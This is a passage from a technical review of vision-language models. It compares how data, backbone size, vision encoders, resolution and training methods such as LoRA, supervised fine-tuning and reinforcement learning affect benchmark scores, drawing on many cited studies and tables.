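| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 74.5 | 58.8 | 38.1 | 56.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 76.3 | 61.8 | 39.4 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.4 | 64.8 | 37.9 | 60.7 |

Phi-4 beats Vicuna on three of the four tests with just over half the parameters, and on MMMU it also beats Gemma-2-9B. Phi-4's developers relied heavily on synthetic text and careful data selection. However, Phi-4 comes last on TextVQA, so better text pretraining may compensate less for a smaller model when the task is to read small print in a photograph.

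LLaMA-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek model have the same architecture and size, and differ only in their later text training. DeepSeek's version was trained to write out long chains of reasoning. It scores lower than LLaMA-3.1-8B on all four tests, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that a backbone's text training can help or hinder its later use with images.

These results make the size gap harder to interpret. If a developer pretrained the larger backbone on more text, part of the apparent effect of size is an effect of data. Suppose it pretrained a 2B backbone on 5 trillion tokens of text and an 8B backbone from the same family on 10 trillion. By the 6ND estimate, the larger one took eight times as much compute. That is three doublings, two from parameters and one from text. If S rises with the logarithm of compute, a third of the difference in S is due to the extra text.

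A true size gap therefore requires equal text pretraining as well as equal image-text data, and few comparisons of published models can establish this.

### When a newer backbone does not help

A newer backbone doesn't always improve a VLM. In *Back to the Barn with LLAMAs*, Horawalavithana, Phillips and colleagues (2026) built VLMs on three generations of Meta's Llama models with the same encoder, data and training code. From the first generation to the third, accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 71.8% to 68.4%. Accuracy on questions about everyday scenes rose from 61.8% to 65.6%, but the test had only 1,000 questions, so the gain is less than two standard errors. Scores for describing geological images fell from 78.5% to 74.0% with the second generation, then rose to 77.8% with the third.

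The drop on ScienceQA contrasts with the result in LLaVA-MORE, where LLaMA-3.1-8B led Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, by 7.3 points on the same benchmark. The type of training probably explains much of this conflict. Horawalavithana and colleagues first trained their models on captions of scientific plots, then fine-tuned them on narrow sets of tasks, including ScienceQA's own training examples. They suggest that success on ScienceQA then depends largely on memorising those examples, so a better backbone helps less. The LLaVA-MORE models were trained more broadly and had to rely more on what the backbone had already learned.

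One task asked VLMs for the latitude and longitude of a place shown in a geological image. VLMs built on the first two generations of the backbone scored zero because they wrote the names of cities and states instead of coordinates, while the VLM built on the third and newest generation scored 76.5%. The scoring gave partial credit for any answer within 5,000 kilometres, and an average of 76.5% corresponds to an error of roughly 1,200 kilometres. The improvement mainly reflects the ability to produce numbers in the right format.

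### Visual ability from text alone

If text pretraining affects visual performance, some kinds of text may help more than others. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning to See Before Seeing* by pretraining language models on different texts and then turning each into a VLM with the same encoder and image-text data. Any systematic difference between the VLMs must have come from the backbone's text pretraining.

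They first trained sixteen 3B language models, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source such as code, literature or web pages. On tests of counting, position and depth, the best VLMs were built on language models trained either on text rich in reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic papers, or on text rich in visual description, such as writing about art and food.

The researchers then used a language model to label passages from all the sources and varied the share of each type. Visual performance kept improving until reasoning text made up about 75% of the total. A small amount of visual description was useful, but adding more soon stopped helping. Of the 24 blends they tested, the best had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. It averaged 32.7% on 16 visual benchmarks, compared with 30.7% for the worst.

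Han and colleagues wanted to find a mixture that would also work for language. They trained 3B models on 11 mixtures of 50 billion tokens each, ranging in steps from one that favoured text tasks to one that favoured visual tasks. The table shows the two extremes and the mixture they judged the best compromise.

| | Favours text tasks | Compromise | Favours visual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text (%) | 33.1 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
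| Visual description (%) | 21.7 | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| Accuracy on text tasks | 53.0 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| Accuracy on visual tasks | 32.4 | 33.3 | 33.4 |

The mixture that was best for images contained less description of the visual world than the one that was best for text. The effect is small, with one point between the two ends of the range, and the researchers trained each model with only one random seed. But the scores rise fairly steadily across the 11 mixtures, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

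The effect held at a larger scale. Han and colleagues trained two 7B models on a trillion tokens each, one with the mixture for text tasks and one with the compromise mixture. After the same image-text training, the model trained on the compromise mixture scored 38.6% and the other scored 37.3%.

The detailed results fit less well with the researchers' explanation that reasoning learned from text carries over to visual reasoning, while perception depends more on the encoder and on image-text training. The 7B model trained on more reasoning text improved mostly on general perception (2.7 points) and on reading text and charts (2.1 points). It gained only 0.7 points on questions that combine knowledge with reasoning and 0.3 on tests of counting, position and depth. It was also better at text tasks, so it may simply have had a stronger backbone overall.

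Other experiments in the paper support the explanation more directly. When the researchers replaced the encoder with two very different ones, extra reasoning text still improved performance on reasoning tasks in much the same way, whereas the results on perception varied with the encoder. They also removed either perception or reasoning examples from the image-text data. Removing perception examples hurt performance more, especially on reading text and charts, but the comparison is uneven because there were 1.8 million perception examples to remove and 0.6 million reasoning examples.

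Training on text can also improve visual reasoning after a model has learned to use images. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that Gemma3-12B, which has a vision encoder, improved on visual tests that required reasoning after further training on text-only reasoning problems. The model gained little or nothing on a visual test that mainly measured factual knowledge.

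### What a larger backbone is good for

Han and colleagues also trained models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of the same web text, which separates the effect of size from that of the amount of text. Larger models and more text both improved the average score, but size mattered much more for reading text and charts. On counting, position and depth, the smaller models soon stopped improving with more text, while the largest continued to improve. Differences in the amount of pretraining text therefore don't fully explain the gap between smaller and larger models.

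A larger backbone might help by reasoning better about what is in an image, or by extracting more from the image in the first place. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TALENT*, separated these steps for questions about tables. A VLM first transcribed the table and described it in words. A language model, which never received the image, then answered the question from this text. The researchers varied the size of each model independently, with these accuracies:

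| | 3B language model | 7B language model | 32B language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B VLM | 74.7 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| 7B VLM | 76.5 | 80.7 | 83.3 |
| 32B VLM | 79.6 | 82.0 | 83.8 |

They summarised the results as

accuracy ≈ 73.01 + 0.84·ln(VLM size) + 2.66·ln(language model size),

with sizes in billions of parameters. Doubling the language model adds about 1.8 points and doubling the VLM about 0.6, so enlarging the reasoning step seems to help three times as much. The equation hides an interaction, though. Going from a 3B to a 32B VLM adds 4.9 points with the smallest language model but only 0.1 with the largest.

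Tables are also an easy case for dividing the work this way, because their contents are already text and can be transcribed with little loss. The pattern reversed on a harder set of 120 questions requiring several calculations. Enlarging the VLM from 3B to 7B added 2.5 points, but enlarging the language model as well added almost nothing. Because 2.5 points is only three questions, this doesn't overturn the main result, but it weakens the claim that reasoning always benefits more from size.

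Perception matters more in tests on a wider range of images. In *Downscaling Intelligence*, Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025) trained VLMs on Qwen3 backbones from 8 billion down to 0.6 billion parameters, with the same encoder and image-text data. With smaller backbones, performance fell modestly on most tasks. It fell most on tasks that depend heavily on looking closely, with drops of 48% on locating objects and 38% on judging which images look alike. Performance on science questions, which draw more on the backbone's knowledge, was largely unaffected.

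Endo and Yeung-Levy then used a two-step arrangement like the one in *TALENT*, in which one model extracts information from the image and another reasons about it. Shrinking only the first model lowered accuracy by 15 points on average for familiar tasks and by 7 points on an outside benchmark, often as much as shrinking only the second. The encoder was the same throughout, so the smaller backbones made poorer use of the same visual information.

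Endo and Yeung-Levy suggest that instruction data requires many separate perceptual skills and that a small backbone can learn only some of them. In support of this, further training on 950,000 captions, which require a more uniform skill, reduced the performance lost by shrinking the backbone. After this training, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters did better in the two-step arrangement than when they answered directly. Data can therefore make up for some of the disadvantage of a small backbone, although these models also received more training.

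The gains from a larger backbone are limited. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 published InternVL and Qwen models, with backbones of 1 to 72 billion parameters, on detailed, high-resolution images. It modelled the share of wrong answers as the sum of a fixed floor, a part that shrinks with backbone size and a part that shrinks with the number of visual tokens. The backbone part is proportional to 1/N^α, where N is the number of backbone parameters. The median α was 0.19 for InternVL and 0.59 for Qwen, so doubling the backbone removes about 12% of this part of the error for InternVL and 34% for Qwen. Larger models within a family often use different vision encoders as well, so some of this reduction may not be due to the backbone.

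Zhao and colleagues also tracked results on each question across every model size and image resolution in a series. In 31% of cases, average accuracy was below 20%. For these questions, the probability assigned to the correct answer rose by only 0.014 from the quarter of settings using the least compute to the quarter using the most, compared with 0.239 for questions of intermediate difficulty. Such failures were more common on reasoning questions (42%) than on perception questions (27%), even though a larger backbone might seem most useful for reasoning.

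## Experiments that change only the architecture

If data explains most performance gaps, different architectures should score about the same when trained on the same data. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (Bugliarello, Cotterell and colleagues, 2020) tested this on an earlier generation of image-text models. Later studies tested the components of modern VLMs in the same way, and a large experiment from November 2026 trained every component from scratch.

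### Five rival models on common data

Bugliarello and colleagues studied ViLBERT, LXMERT, VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER, which all extend the language model BERT. These models do not write free-form answers, so researchers fine-tuned them separately for each task. Their developers had used different datasets and disagreed about whether to process words and image regions together in one network (single-stream) or in separate networks that exchange information (dual-stream). ViLBERT's developers reported that two streams worked better, and UNITER's reported the opposite.

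The researchers retrained all five on the same 2.77 million captioned images, with the same objectives and settings.

| | Streams | Questions about images (VQAv2) | Locating objects (RefCOCO+) | Checking statements (NLVR2) | Finding the right caption (Flickr30k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 2 | 68.7 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| LXMERT | 2 | 67.1 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 62.5 |
| VL-BERT | 1 | 68.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 68.5 |
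| VisualBERT | 1 | 68.2 | 69.7 | 71.3 | 75.5 |
| UNITER | 1 | 68.8 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 74.2 |

Most of the gaps were small. LXMERT had clearly been the best at answering questions in the published results, probably because its original training included question-answering data, but it came last in these experiments. Repeating the pretraining with ten random seeds showed that chance alone could move a model's score by more than a point on several tasks. LXMERT's caption score in the table is 10 points below its average over the ten runs.

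The number of streams made a statistically significant difference on only one of five measures. Bugliarello and colleagues concluded that training data and settings such as the learning rate accounted for most of the reported differences.

Some effects of architecture remained, though. The differences between individual models were significant on all five measures. The three single-stream models differed only in their embedding layer, which turns words and image regions into vectors. VisualBERT's embedding layer leaves out the position of each region, and the model did worse than the other two at locating objects. Embedding layers had received little attention in the debate over single-stream and dual-stream models.

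Identical settings also put LXMERT at a disadvantage. Its developers had trained it for 20 passes through the data, but the shared settings used only 10, and LXMERT seems to have needed more. A comparison that changes only the architecture can still favour the design that best suits the chosen settings.

### Resolution and connectors

Image resolution had one of the most consistent effects among the choices that researchers tested in 2024. In *MM1*, McKinzie, Gan and colleagues (2024) changed one part of Apple's VLM at a time. Raising the resolution from 224 to 336 pixels square improved scores by about 3 points, while doubling the size of the vision encoder usually added less than one. In *Prismatic VLMs*, Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) also found a significant gain from higher resolution, but they warn that doubling the resolution quadruples the number of image patches and can multiply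 the attention computation by 16.

Higher resolution usually means more visual tokens, so the gain could come from either. *ConvLLaVA* (2024) kept the number of tokens fixed and still found that higher resolution improved general question answering and document reading. In *To Preserve or To Compress* (2024), going from 224 to 336 pixels helped every type of connector, especially on fine visual detail, but going to 448 added little. The study attributes this partly to a lack of training data for the higher resolution. If so, the value of increasing resolution depends on the data.

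McKinzie and colleagues compared three types of connector that compress an image into a fixed number of tokens, and found that all three performed almost equally well after instruction tuning. Laurençon and colleagues, by contrast, gained 8.5 points by adding a learned compression module, which also cut the number of visual tokens from 729 to 64. The two results are compatible because only Laurençon and colleagues compared compression with no compression. They also kept the encoder and backbone frozen, so only the connector could adapt.

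Laurençon and colleagues also found that the ranking of two designs can depend on the training method. One design places the visual tokens alongside the text in the backbone's input. The other, called cross-attention, uses extra layers inside the backbone to retrieve information from the image. With frozen backbones, cross-attention scored 66.7 and the first design scored 60.3. When the researchers also trained small additions to the backbones' weights, cross-attention scored 67.3 and the first design scored 69.5.

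### Why comparing pretrained encoders also compares data

Karamcheti and colleagues tried four encoders in the same VLM. CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained with captions, did much better than DINOv2 and an encoder trained to classify photographs. The training objective could explain this, but CLIP and SigLIP were also trained on sketches, diagrams and other web images that were missing from the other encoders' training data.

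McKinzie and colleagues added 300 million synthetic captions to an encoder's training set and kept its architecture and resolution the same. The VLM's average score with four worked examples in the prompt rose from 57.0 to 60.0, about as much as it rose when they raised the resolution.

Laurençon and colleagues gained 3.3 points by replacing CLIP with SigLIP, but the swap also raised the image resolution from 224 to 384 pixels. EVA-CLIP-5B, a much larger encoder, came within half a point of SigLIP while using 224-pixel images. Replacing the language backbone, Llama-1-7B, with Mistral-7B brought a larger gain of 5.1 points.

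Different encoders can also complement each other. Karamcheti and colleagues joined the DINOv2 and SigLIP vectors for each patch, which left the number of visual tokens unchanged. This improved results by 5 to 10% on locating objects and several other difficult tests. Combining DINOv2 with CLIP did not significantly improve overall results and made the model worse at reading text.

The team then combined its best choices in a model trained on the same image-text data as LLaVA-1.5, with the same training budget. The new model did better on all 12 benchmarks. The image-text data cannot explain this lead, but the lead is not purely architectural either, because the new model also had a different language backbone and a simpler training procedure.

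The choice of benchmarks affects how much the encoder seems to matter. In *Cambrian-1*, Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) trained VLMs with 23 encoders and tested them with and without the images. On ScienceQA, MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, removing the image lowered the average score by less than five points. A better encoder can add little accuracy on questions that the backbone can answer without the image, so an average containing many such questions will understate the effect of visual architecture.

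Cocchi and colleagues extended their LLaVA-MORE comparison to encoders, replacing CLIP with DINOv2, SigLIP or SigLIP2 under the LLaVA-1.5 training recipe. This holds the image-text training constant, but the encoders still differ in pretraining data and compute. Researchers can remove these differences only by training their own encoders.

### Lifetime compute

In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University changed only the architecture. They trained every part of every model from scratch, including the language backbone, to separate three things that a pretrained encoder provides at once: visual features learned earlier, parameters used only for images, and a separate stage of processing before image and text interact.

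| | Visual features learned earlier | Parameters only for images | Separate stage before the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encoder trained from scratch | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vision-only modules inside the backbone | No | Yes | No |
| No encoder | No | No | No |

The researchers compared these designs at equal lifetime compute, the total training compute of every stage that produced the model:

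C(lifetime) = C(encoder pretraining) + C(text-only pretraining) + C(joint training on images and text).

A stage that a model skips counts as zero. They left out the final instruction tuning, which followed the same recipe for every model.

Matching models only on joint-training compute favours pretrained encoders, because the compute used to pretrain them isn't counted. Suppose the total training budget is 1.04 × 10²² operations and pretraining the encoder takes 15% of it. The model with the pretrained encoder then has 85% left for joint training, while a model whose encoder starts from scratch can use the whole budget for joint training.

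This uncounted compute can be very large for publicly available encoders. SigLIP 2 was trained on 40 billion image-text examples, or about 10 trillion image tokens. For an encoder of 0.4 billion parameters, the 6ND estimate gives about 2.4 × 10²² operations. That is more than twice the budget in the example and close to DatologyAI's estimate for the entire image-text training of Qwen3-VL-2B.

Brown and colleagues used backbones modelled on Qwen3, mainly with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on a mixture of 70% text and 30% captioned images, then tested each on 16 visual benchmarks in four equally weighted groups.

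### What an encoder adds

The table shows results for a backbone with 1.7 billion parameters and a lifetime budget of 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. The encoder has 0.4 billion parameters. The last two models instead have 0.4 billion extra parameters in the shared backbone.

| | Average | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained from scratch | 44.4 | 57.2 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 46.5 |
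| No encoder | 39.0 | 50.7 | 35.0 | 25.2 | 45.0 |
| No encoder, wider backbone | 38.6 | 48.5 | 34.2 | 29.3 | 42.2 |
| No encoder, deeper backbone | 38.7 | 50.0 | 33.2 | 26.3 | 45.4 |

Removing the encoder lowered the average score by 5.4 points, and 60% of this loss came from tasks that involve reading text and charts. Scores on knowledge questions hardly changed. Enlarging the backbone slightly improved scores on text-only tests but did not improve them on image tests.

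This is partly because a larger backbone uses more compute per token, so these models trained on fewer tokens. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the number of tokens the same and let the larger models use more compute. Adding 0.8 billion shared parameters then brought the encoder-free model to 44.4, compared with 44.2 for the model with an encoder. Shared parameters can therefore replace an encoder, but in this case that took twice as many parameters as the encoder has and about a third more compute.

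Brown and colleagues repeated the comparison with backbones from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, enlarging the encoder in proportion. The encoder-free model trailed at every size. They fitted these equations to the average scores:

with an encoder: score = 13.7 + 4.40 ln N + 5.25 ln D

without an encoder: score = 10.8 + 4.40 ln N + 4.75 ln D

N is the number of backbone parameters in billions, excluding the token embeddings. D is the compute budget, measured as the number of tokens, in billions, that a text-only model of the same size could train on. For the 1.7B backbone (N = 1.41) at D = 90, the second equation predicts a score of 33.7 without an encoder. A model with an encoder reaches that score at about D = 34, so the encoder-free model needs about 2.7 times as much compute. For backbones from 1.7B to 6.4B, the factor is between 2.6 and 3.1.

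The effect of architecture can also be mistaken for an effect of size. In these experiments, a 3.2B backbone without an encoder used 3.7 times as much training compute as a 1.7B backbone with one, but both scored 39.9. Someone who saw only these two scores might conclude that the extra parameters did not improve performance.

The factor of about three may not hold for much longer training runs. The fitted equations imply that the encoder's lead grows with training, but in the separate 4B runs the lead shrank from 6.8 points at the smallest budget to 2.8 at the largest. The largest budget was equivalent to 1.11 trillion text tokens, well below what many commercial models use.

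### Moving the vision parameters into the backbone

The encoder's parameters need not form a separate network. Each backbone layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token individually. Brown and colleagues added a second one that only image tokens use. Leaving out normalisation, the update is

h′ = h + F(h) + m · V(h),

where h is a token's vector, F is the shared network and V is the vision-only network. The value of m is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text tokens, so text passes through the layer exactly as before.

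The researchers added 0.4 billion parameters in different places, keeping the data and lifetime compute the same. The backbone has 28 layers.

| Position of the added parameters | Tokens that use them | Average visual score |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 layers | Image | 45.0 |
| All 28 layers, with narrower networks | Image | 39.4 |
| 8 layers spread through the backbone | Image | 37.6 |
| Last 8 layers | Image | 35.1 |
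| First 8 layers | Image and text | 42.3 |

Placing the vision-only networks in the first eight layers matched the separate encoder, which scored 44.4, but placing them in the last eight was worse than adding none. The two placements differ by almost 10 points with the same data, compute and number of parameters. Architecture can therefore have a large effect, at least when one of the designs is poor.

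Brown and colleagues suggest that image tokens benefit most from separate processing while they are still close to raw pixels. In line with this, image tokens changed mostly within the first eight layers of these models but kept changing well into the shared middle layers of the encoder-free model.

The preferred version also has vision-only attention weights. It scored only 42.6 at this budget but tied with the separate encoder at 46.5 when the budget doubled, so a single result can be off by a point or two. At the largest budget, it scored 49.2 at 1.7B and 54.3 at 4B, compared with 48.9 and 54.5 for the separate encoder. For requests with images, it produced the first token after 182 milliseconds at 1.7B, compared with 210 for the encoder. The separate encoder therefore seems unnecessary, as long as images have their own parameters early in the model.

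### More encoder pretraining did not help

Pretraining the encoder brought little or no benefit in these experiments. With a 1.7B backbone and a budget of 1.04 × 10²² operations, the encoder trained from scratch scored 49.0. Encoders pretrained with four different objectives scored between 47.2 and 49.3 when pretraining took 15% of the budget. Raising pretraining's share to 60% clearly lowered the scores. With a 4B backbone and a smaller budget, the encoder trained from scratch scored 51.2 and the three pretrained ones between 46.5 and 48.1.

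In these results, the encoder's pretraining counts toward the model's total training, but developers can often download a pretrained encoder for free. Brown and colleagues therefore also compared models given the same joint training, without counting the encoder's pretraining. Increasing that pretraining more than sixfold raised the encoder's accuracy at classifying photographs from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the VLM's score fell from 43.2 to 41.6. A VLM whose encoder was trained from scratch scored 43.5.

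The researchers also tested the usual starting point, a backbone already trained on text, by training a 1.7B backbone on a trillion tokens of text before adding images. The model scored 48.6 with an encoder trained from scratch, 43.5 with a free pretrained encoder and 39.8 without an encoder. Tuning the learning rate raised the pretrained encoder's score to 46.1, still below that of the encoder trained from scratch. The model with the encoder trained from scratch led the encoder-free model by 8.8 points, compared with 3.9 when training included images from the start, so the same architectural choice mattered more after text-only pretraining.

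These findings don't mean that LLaVA-style models could do without a pretrained encoder. Karamcheti and colleagues used 665,000 instruction examples in their standard single-stage training, probably far too few to learn vision from scratch. Brown and colleagues trained their 1.7B models on roughly 180 million captioned images in training runs of 2.34 × 10²¹ operations. With that much joint training, a model can learn what a pretrained encoder would otherwise have provided.

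The pretrained encoders in this study were trained on the same images that the VLMs later used. A public encoder trained on other images might add knowledge that joint training does not supply, and Brown and colleagues say their results do not rule this out.

### Why an earlier study found no advantage for encoders

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, a study of 457 trained models. They found that using an encoder had no inherent advantage and that models without one did better at small sizes. Brown and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the encoder's learning rate and how performance was measured.

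The learning rate controls how much training changes the parameters at each step. Shukor and colleagues trained their encoder at a lower rate than the backbone, choosing the best of one tenth, one hundredth and one thousandth of the backbone's rate. They did not try the full rate. Brown and colleagues tested the effect of this choice with a 1B backbone:

| Encoder's learning rate relative to the backbone's | Average visual score |
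|---|---|
| Same | 36.3 |
| One tenth | 32.8 |
| One hundredth | 31.2 |
| No encoder | 31.0 |

The encoder's lead almost disappeared at one hundredth of the backbone's rate. Most of the drop occurred between the full rate and one tenth of it, a range the earlier study had not explored.

The performance measure could also hide the encoder's benefit. Shukor and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to the average of three losses, on captions, interleaved text and images, and plain text. An encoder cannot improve predictions of plain text, and it made little difference to the loss on interleaved documents. If it lowers the caption loss by 0.15 and leaves the others unchanged, the average falls by only 0.05. In one of Brown and colleagues' comparisons at 1.7B, the models with and without an encoder had the same average loss, but the one with an encoder scored 4.8 points higher on visual questions.

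The captions may have contributed too. Shukor and colleagues used the original text attached to web images, while Brown and colleagues used more detailed captions written by another model. When Brown and colleagues combined web captions with an encoder learning rate of one hundredth, the encoder-free model had the lower caption loss, as in the earlier study. They reproduced this only with their two smallest backbones, and they say only that the earlier result may reflect an under-trained encoder or an averaged loss. Still, they could make the encoder's advantage disappear and return by changing the training settings, which is good evidence that those settings mattered.

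The disagreement resembles the problem with LXMERT. An unsuitable training setting can make a useful design look worthless, so a null result for architecture is convincing only if the researchers tuned the training for each design.

### Limits of the encoder experiments

Brown and colleagues tested only dense backbones, which use all their parameters for every token, and none larger than 6.4 billion parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. The study also did not include reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether the encoder's advantage would survive the post-training that many released models receive. Brown and colleagues used a model with an encoder to choose the 70:30 mixture of text and captioned images, and another mixture might suit the encoder-free design better.

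In one case, a model without an encoder matched the model with an encoder, at 40.2. The standard encoder-free model, which converts each patch of pixels into a vector with a single linear layer, scored 36.9. To build the better model, the researchers replaced that layer with a four-layer network of 44 million parameters and gave it images of 640 by 640 pixels, compressed into the usual 256 tokens.

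The comparison was unequal because the encoder received images of only 224 by 224 pixels, about an eighth the pixel count of the larger images. In a separate comparison, the richer network scored 3.1 points below the single linear layer when it also trained on 224-pixel images. Higher resolution can therefore compensate for a missing encoder, but the study did not test whether the encoder would regain its lead if it also trained on the larger images.

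### Whether architecture matters

These experiments show that architecture affects VLM performance, but it may still explain little of the gap between many published models. If an encoder adds five points but every model in a comparison has one, having one explains none of the differences between them. The remaining architectural choices, such as the type of connector, often have smaller effects. Architecture explains more of the gap when the comparison includes encoder-free models or large differences in resolution.

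Whether data or architecture has the larger effect also depends on which alternatives researchers compare. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, increasing the share of captioned-image data from 10% to 30% raised the score by 2.2 points, from 41.2 to 43.4, while adding an encoder raised it by 5.4 points. McKinzie and colleagues raised their zero-shot score from 25.8 to 39.3 by increasing the share of captions, a much larger effect than they found for resolution or encoder size. DatologyAI's data curation also brought a larger gain than adding an encoder did in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

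The effect of architecture also depends on the skill tested. The encoder's advantage was 13 points for text and charts but less than one point for knowledge questions. Architecture is therefore a more plausible explanation for a gap in document reading than for one in science knowledge.

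## Experiments that change only the training method

Researchers can fairly easily hold the data fixed while changing when they introduce images or which parameters they update. Comparing supervised learning with reinforcement learning this way is harder, because the two methods don't learn from the same text.

### When to introduce images

Developers usually finish pretraining the backbone on text before they add images. Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025), in *Should VLMs Be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, tested whether adding images earlier works better. They trained about 300 models, and their main experiments used a backbone of 1.4 billion parameters whose full pretraining covered 4.3 trillion tokens of text. They copied the backbone at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of that pretraining. They then trained each copy on 28 billion more tokens, 90% text and 10% captioned images, followed by four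 passes through LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction examples.

Scores on image tasks rose with the amount of text pretraining done before images were introduced, up to the 80% point, and then fell. Averaged over six tasks, the copy given images at 80% scored about 2 points higher than the copy given them after text pretraining had finished, despite having been trained on 860 billion fewer tokens of text.

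The 2-point gain may come from the learning rate rather than the timing itself. Pretraining gradually lowers the learning rate, and at the 80% point it was still high enough for training to continue as before. By the end it was close to zero, so the researchers had to raise it again to train the finished model on images. Raising the rate can damage what a model has already learned.

When Keh and colleagues trained models from scratch, introducing images at the start did not help, and a larger share of captions lowered both image and text scores. These models had only 28 billion tokens to learn both language and vision, so the result may not apply to longer runs. Brown and colleagues also trained on images from the start, but with much larger training budgets, and got better visual scores with 30% captioned images than with 10%.

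In a check at 7 billion parameters, the model that received images about halfway through pretraining beat a conventionally trained one by an average of 3.2 points on the six tasks, with the largest gains in reading text and locating objects. But the conventional model received extra text in place of the captions, so the gain can't be attributed to timing alone.

### Instruction data before fine-tuning

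In another experiment, Keh and colleagues kept the image share at 10% and replaced some or all of the captions with instruction examples. This lowered scores on image tasks, and the best mixture contained no instruction data. By contrast, DataComp-VLM's best mixture was 70% instruction data, and DatologyAI trained its models almost entirely on instruction data.

Scale is unlikely to explain the conflict. DataComp-VLM's 2-billion-parameter models trained on 25 billion tokens, and Keh and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 28 billion. The training stages differ more. All of Keh and colleagues' models went through instruction tuning, so even those previously trained only on captions learned to answer questions. DataComp-VLM's base models had no such stage, so they could learn to answer questions about images only from the training mixture.

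Repetition may matter too. Keh and colleagues used the same instruction collection in both stages, and it is far smaller than DataComp-VLM's pool. At up to 1,024 tokens per example, the collection contains at most 0.7 billion tokens. If instruction examples made up all of a model's image data, a tenth of the 28-billion-token run, the model would have gone through the collection about four times before fine-tuning added four more passes. In a separate test, fine-tuning for more than four passes lowered performance, and Keh and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause.

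The experiment is therefore good evidence against repeating a small instruction set, but weak evidence against using instruction data early. Testing the effect of early use would require different instruction examples in each stage.

### Which parameters to update

A developer can freeze the pretrained encoder and backbone, train all their parameters, or use low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

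W′ = W + (α/r) · BA,

where B and A are two narrow matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α sets the size of the correction. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. With r = 32, B and A together have about 262,000, or 1.6% as many.

How much adapters help depends on the architecture. Laurençon and colleagues found that adapters helped far more when visual tokens entered through the backbone's input than when the model used cross-attention. The cross-attention design has more new parameters, so freezing the pretrained parts restricted it less. Training every parameter of the input-based design was unstable, even when the researchers lowered the learning rate or unfroze the parts gradually, so part of the benefit of adapters was that they made training stable.

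The evidence on training the vision encoder is mixed. Karamcheti and colleagues found that it hurt performance, while Tong and colleagues found that it helped. Laurençon and colleagues suggest that their result differed from Karamcheti's because they used adapters instead of full training. Keh and colleagues tested 79-million-parameter models and concluded that frozen encoders did better, but in their published scores the trained encoders are 9 to 10 points ahead.

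Updating fewer parameters can also protect existing abilities. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models to name objects in 10,000 photographs and then tested them on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of objects. Before fine-tuning, the 3B model scored 60.5% on ImageNet-R and the 7B model scored 57.3%.

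| Accuracy on ImageNet-R after training | 3B, adapters | 3B, all parameters | 7B, adapters | 7B, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.2 | 35.0 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.7 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 46.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning scored about 20 points lower when it updated every parameter than when it used adapters, though a lower learning rate might have prevented some of the drop. The choice also affected the comparison with reinforcement learning, which scored 2 to 3 points higher than supervised fine-tuning when both used adapters and 16 to 18 points higher when both updated every parameter.

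### Why supervised and reinforcement learning are hard to match

Published models seldom allow a fair comparison of training methods, because their training stages use different data. Qian and colleagues used 16.81 billion tokens for LoopVL's supervised fine-tuning, then 6 million tokens from another dataset for reinforcement learning. Any change in score after reinforcement learning could come from the new data or the new method.

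Giving both methods the same questions only partly solves this. *ViSurf* (2025) describes the difference formally: both methods use the same images and questions, but supervised fine-tuning takes its target answers from a fixed set. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question by calculating for each

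advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question, and the two correct ones receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the question.

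Reinforcement learning creates new training text, which changes as the model improves. A supervised comparison needs worked answers from another source. *VisionThink* (2025) used answers written by GPT-4o, so its supervised model differed from its reinforcement-learning model in the source of its training text as well as in the training method.

Training a student model on a stronger teacher model's answers is a form of distillation, in which the student learns the teacher's abilities from text. Comparing this method with reinforcement learning, in which the student trains on its own answers, therefore partly measures the effect of where the answers come from.

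### Card games and street navigation

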